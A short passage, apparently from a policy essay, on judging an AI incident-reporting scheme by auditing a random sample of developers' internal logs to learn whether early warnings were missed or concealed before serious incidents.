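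Alexander's question applies to this scheme too. Suppose that after two years, developers had reported several serious incidents but no earlier warnings related to them. Either there were no warnings, or developers had missed or concealed them. Investigators could find out which by checking a random sample of internal logs, much as the hospital researchers checked patients' notes. If the logs contained unreported warnings, legislators would need to improve detection, protection or penalties. If they contained none, more reporting would do little to prevent the next serious incident, and the case for restricting models before release would be stronger.
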